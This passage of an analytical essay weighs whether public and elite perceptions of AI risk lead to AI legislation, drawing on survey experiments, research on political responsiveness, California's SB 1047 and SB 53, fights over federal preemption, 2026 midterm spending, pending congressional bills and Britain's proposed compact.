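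The preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally, as Gates would expect. But the researchers measured these perceptions and did not assign them, so this part of the study, like a poll, can't show that the perceptions caused the preference.

It is also easy to give up "innovation" when nobody says what it includes. None of the proposals was described as raising prices, delaying a medical treatment or letting a Chinese company take the lead. The polls that campaigners cite often leave out such drawbacks too. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, but voters have little reason to refuse one when no drawbacks are mentioned.

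A harder test would add those drawbacks to the proposals. Different versions of a law might delay new models by three months or two years, raise the price of AI services by 5% or 30%, and take effect with or without China accepting the same limits. The researchers could then estimate how much delay or expense people would accept for a given safety measure, and whether they would still want it if China refused to follow.

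### After the survey

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no differences between the groups, either on whether politicians should intervene or on any particular policy. The follow-up would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect if it had fully lasted, but could easily have missed it if only half remained. Donald Trump was also elected and the German government fell between the two surveys, and these events may have outweighed the effect of reading three paragraphs.

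The effects of factual information may last longer, at least for a few days. In early 2023, researchers hired about 1,500 American workers to rate the tone of expert comments, which were mostly about AI's benefits, mostly about its harms, or about fashion. Four to seven days later, the workers answered a survey from what looked like a different employer. It asked whether they supported using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who had read about AI's harms were 8 points less likely to support this, and those who had read about its benefits were 12 points more likely. Neither set of AI comments had much effect on support for using AI in parole decisions, where opposition was already strong.

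The comments about harms hardly changed the views of workers who already distrusted AI. Similarly, in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. Only 11% of participants' written opinions about AI and jobs were optimistic to begin with. Most Americans already say they are worried about AI, so Gates may have fewer people left to convince than he thinks.

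The 2023 experiment also tested direct experience. Researchers told some workers that an algorithm had chosen their task and others that a manager had, and they denied some in each group a better-paid task. Workers who were told an algorithm had chosen were less satisfied and made less effort, but their opinions about the use of AI in government did not change. However, only two dollars were at stake. Losing a career to AI, which no experiment can randomly assign, might change someone's politics completely.

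A single survey message also can't show the effect of months of news. Survey participants have to pay attention: Battiston and colleagues required them to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, and Hou and colleagues discarded the answers of people who failed a reading test. Outside a survey, most people would scroll past. But they would also hear the same warning many times, discuss it with friends and see how politicians respond, so the effect could build up. They would hear rebuttals too, which could weaken the effect, as the balanced statement had a smaller effect than the pessimistic one.

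People who seek out a longer discussion may change their minds more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of attendees who had known little about extinction risk from AI raised their estimates after the Harvard event, and none lowered them. Among the few self-described experts, the only changes were downward. The event had no control group, and its audience had chosen to spend an evening on the topic, which most of the people Gates wants to reach would not do.

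Evidence from real events is mixed. Concern among Americans rose by 14 points as ChatGPT spread, but their opinion of AI's pace barely changed after the Hugging Face break-in. The 14-point rise was larger than the shift the pessimistic statement produced in demand for intervention. To measure the effect of a sustained campaign, researchers could recruit several thousand people, send a random half of them a weekly summary of AI news for six months, and then compare how many in each half had contacted their representatives.

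## How perception gaps affect the chances of AI regulation

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, yet by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. Gates hopes a better understanding of the danger will change this. But in the main cases so far, lawmakers who took the danger seriously disagreed about which rules to adopt and which level of government should make them.

### From perceived risk to law

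Perceptions of AI risk could affect legislation in several ways. Voters may demand rules and punish politicians who refuse them, but a legislator can safely ignore an opinion that 80% of her voters hold if it doesn't affect how any of them vote. Experts can persuade officials directly. Organised groups lobby and pay for campaigns, both for and against rules. A sudden event, such as a large cyberattack, can make politicians take up a problem they had been ignoring.

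John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why such events only sometimes lead to laws. Kingdon argued that a law becomes possible when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready and the political mood is favourable, at the same time. These "policy windows" close quickly. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to change US policy, because an organised community of experts was pressing for earthquake safety and no comparable group did the same for hurricanes.

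A legislator's decision also depends on how well a bill would work and what it would cost, not only on perceived risk. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and that a certain bill would have a 10% chance of preventing it. The bill is then worth 0.01 × 0.1 × $1 trillion = $1 billion. If it would cost the economy $2 billion, she should vote against it. If she came to think the disaster was 5% likely, the bill would be worth $5 billion and she should vote for it. But if she also thought the bill had only a 1% chance of preventing the disaster, it would be worth $500 million and she should still vote against it.

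A lawmaker who thinks AI risk is low can truthfully say that a bill to reduce it costs too much for what it does. An objection to the bill may therefore reflect a low estimate of the risk, so a lawmaker's stated reasons are only partial evidence of why she voted no.

### Does public opinion move policy?

Older studies found that US federal policy agrees with the majority about two-thirds of the time. That could happen even if officials listened only to the rich, as long as rich people and business groups often want what the majority wants. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) tried to separate these influences by putting the preferences of average citizens, well-off citizens and interest groups on 1,779 proposed policies into one statistical model. It found that well-off citizens and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens and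 mass-membership groups had little or none.

If that is right, public worry about AI will do little by itself to produce a law. But the finding has had critics for more than a decade. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, points out that the "affluent" in this research are people at the 90th income percentile. In 2022 that meant a family income of about $155,000, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. The policy preferences of this group correlated at 0.94 with those of people on middle incomes, so it is very hard to tell which group officials were following.

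In earlier work with the same data, Gilens had tried to solve this problem by looking only at policies on which two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues that this can make officials look unresponsive to the poor when they aren't. These made-up figures show how:

| | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share of policies adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
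| Policies the affluent like more | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Policies the affluent like more | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Policies the poor like more | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Policies the poor like more | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Within each pair of rows, policies with more support among the poor are adopted more often. But across all four rows, an average of 30% of policies are adopted whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support them, so the opinion of the poor seems not to matter. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The reversal does not prove that the poor have influence, because officials who looked only at what the affluent want would produce the same figures. Enns accepts that the data cannot show which income group officials respond to.

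Enns and Gilens had already argued about this in 2015. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns found that policy ends up about where it would if officials represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied that this was "democracy by coincidence" and thought it insufficient. In *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), Enns answered that if the middle class had gotten its way as often as the affluent on the policies in dispute, only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have changed, or 1.1% of the proposals.

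Enns's most relevant result for AI is that policy change reflected what the public as a whole wanted, even after he accounted for the positions of business and mass-membership groups. The conflict over AI is less between higher- and lower-paid workers than between a worried public and some very rich companies and investors. The data don't cover the views of billionaires, though both Enns and his opponents suspect that billionaires have a great deal of influence.

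Gilens and Page also cite the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who thought business tends to win when a conflict involves few people and attracts little attention. If he was right, companies should do better in negotiations over the details of a bill than in a public fight over whether to have one.

### California's veto and its later law

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and about 60% of voters supported it in the most balanced poll. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway. In his veto message he agreed with the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, so it would have covered harmless uses of a large model and missed smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security".

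OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to hire outside auditors or to be able to shut their models down.

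The two bills are useful to compare because they had the same state, governor and author, and national concern about AI hardly changed between them in Pew's surveys, but they proposed different remedies. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. Their report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener used it in writing SB 53. The new bill met less resistance from the industry, and Anthropic endorsed it.

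Disagreement over the remedy and company opposition therefore explain the veto better than low perceived risk does. It is harder to tell which mattered more, because Newsom's reasons overlapped with the companies'. He may also have thought catastrophe less likely than Wiener did. But he signed SB 53, which covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so he evidently thought such events likely enough to justify a law.

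### Who gets to make the rules

State laws like SB 53 would lose much of their force under preemption, in which a federal law stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China.

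Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the budget bill, later said she hadn't known the clause was in it and would have voted no if she had. She thought the clause violated states' rights and that it was dangerous to restrict the states when nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. The clause had the most success while few people had noticed it, as Schattschneider would have predicted.

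In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exceptions, then abandoned it because she thought it left children and musicians unprotected. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties also objected. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. That margin overstates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, who had led the push for preemption, voted for removal once the clause was clearly going to fail.

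Concern about AI affected the outcome here, but it was mostly concern about children and artists rather than extinction. Federalism was at least as important, because a senator who thought AI harmless could still vote to protect her state's right to regulate it. The argument about China was not enough to save the clause.

Supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so Congress would still have to act.

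Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the next attempt, a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would have set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, with requirements that varied by developer size.

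The break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents that summer were the kind of events that might open a policy window. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and organisations as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders. They said the incidents made binding federal standards and independent audits necessary, and asked Congress not to give up strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026).

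No federal law followed. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Congress had a visible problem and proposals that members had drafted before the break-in. In Kingdon's terms, the missing condition was favorable politics, because Republicans controlled both houses and the president opposed slowing AI down. The November election ended Republican control of Congress, and Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concluded that it had upended Republican plans for preemption.

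### Money and votes in the midterms

Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give money directly to candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms. Those that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million, while those that wanted strict safety rules or opposed the power of AI companies spent $44.4 million.

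Some of the money supporting regulation also came from the AI industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, a network that backs candidates of both parties who favour binding rules for AI labs. The main donors to the opposing network, Leading the Future, were investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. Brockman later co-wrote one of the safety-standards proposals that Gates endorsed in December. People can evidently worry about AI and still pay to defeat candidates who want stricter regulation than they do.

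Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races in Gage's count. Two groups hostile to the AI industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted ten candidates, and all ten lost. Most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave. The losses therefore don't necessarily show that voters punished the industry's allies.

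Public First's results suggest that party mattered more. All four Democrats Gage lists won, including Wiener, who will now sit in Congress, while four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. Gilens and Page similarly argue that a group's success rate in lobbying doesn't measure its influence, because groups may choose fights they expect to win.

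Analysts disagree about how much AI influenced voters. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks it decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the pollster raised the subject, and the 56% combines fear of AI with anger about electricity bills.

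The local ballot measures are better evidence because people voted on the issue itself. They voted against data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. The results show strong opposition to the buildings, but they don't show how many of those voters worry about losing control of AI.

The election could still lead to AI laws if politicians believe AI mattered. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda. Hashim thinks the industry's defeats will make members of Congress less afraid of its money. A legislator may also act because she expects voters to care more by 2028, even if few cared in 2026.

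However, attention from politicians doesn't guarantee a law. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a column in which the journalist Casey Newton compares AI with social media. After 2016, politicians argued about social media for years, but Congress never passed meaningful regulation and left the matter mainly to judges and juries.

### Three bills in Congress

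*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although preemption had been central to the debate only months before.

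| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main difference | No binding federal safety standards | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |

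The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

The first obstacle is getting enough votes. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have 55 or 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. They would need at least four Republican votes, and so far only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

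The president could still veto the bill, as *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. WilmerHale counts 55 Democrats in the Senate and 256 in the House, so an override would also need the votes of 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives.

Low perceived risk may matter here, because Trump has called claims of serious harm from AI a "hoax". But his administration has taken some precautions. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect make the administration's current approach official, and a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill after such a heavy defeat, though he admits that nothing is certain with Trump.

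Supporters of regulation also disagree about how strict it should be. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models legally harder to block than they already were. This is one journalist's judgment, but if the draft is weak, ignorance of the danger can't be the reason, because few companies have warned about AI more loudly than Anthropic. Others think the bills in Congress are too mild. Fried reports that the president of the American Federation of Teachers demanded an immediate pause on advanced AI systems that pose catastrophic risks.

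People who underestimate the speed of AI may write laws that take effect too late. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt AI development almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. That might be reasonable if AI progresses as slowly as LEAP's median expert expected in the spring. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will be able to replace the best human researchers before most of the rules apply. Gates's complaint about pace is more persuasive on when laws should take effect than on whether Congress should legislate at all.

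### Britain's call for an agreement

In Britain, expert advice seems to have mattered more than elections or campaign money. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree while Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Under the plan, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check developers' work. Governments should also keep AI away from people who would misuse it.

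Burnham quoted a letter he had received the day before from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute wrote that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though this remains "highly uncertain", according to the transcript published by committee member Liam Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also told him current safety methods have "significant limitations".

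Burnham, who had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, told the committee that people in the labs were themselves becoming worried about the pace and thought governments should intervene. This gives some support to Gates's account of what executives say in private.

Britain's case fits Gates's theory best. A head of government learned that AI was advancing faster than expected, became more worried and changed his policy. But cyberattacks also influenced him. An attack, probably AI-assisted, had just hit Britain's work and pensions department, and Burnham said that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined. It's impossible to tell how much the letter would have influenced him without these attacks.

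His announcement also shows that a leader can accept the danger and still leave much undone. The only bill in it concerned cybersecurity, and the compact is still a proposal. Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, so a strict British law would have limited reach. An international agreement would have to satisfy both the United States and China, and each may fear the other will break it. Here, international rivalry is a bigger obstacle than low perceived risk.

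### When fear leads to bad rules

More fear of AI would not necessarily produce better laws. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein argued in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) that a vivid story can make a danger seem more likely, which leads more people to repeat the story and makes the danger seem more likely still. Activists and companies can encourage this for their own purposes, and politicians may then spend heavily on a small risk while neglecting larger ones.

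A policy that reduces a danger people dread can increase one they hardly notice, as happened with nuclear power in Germany. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany decided to close its reactors sooner than planned. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal replaced much of the lost electricity, and that most of the resulting cost came from deaths caused by air pollution.

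Data centre bans could become AI's version of this mistake. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs expects temporary bans to affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. The bans might spare local residents noise and higher electricity bills, and perhaps slow AI for a while. But they don't require anyone to test a model, and Newton notes that companies can build in other states or countries. Politicians could still tell voters they had done something about AI.

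Frightened legislators may also pass rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Industry campaign groups argue that regulation protects established companies from competition and helps China. They have an interest in saying so, but expensive licences can keep small competitors out. The original FRONTIER Act tried to avoid this by setting lighter requirements for smaller developers.

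The argument against exaggerated fear depends on knowing that the fear is exaggerated. That was easier to judge for nuclear power, which had decades of accident records, than it is for AI systems that don't exist yet. Too little fear can also lead to bad rules, such as a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws when nobody knows what AI will be able to do by the end of the ban. Rules on incident reporting and independent testing are easier to defend, because they would give governments earlier warning of a serious danger and would cost relatively little if the danger turned out to be small.
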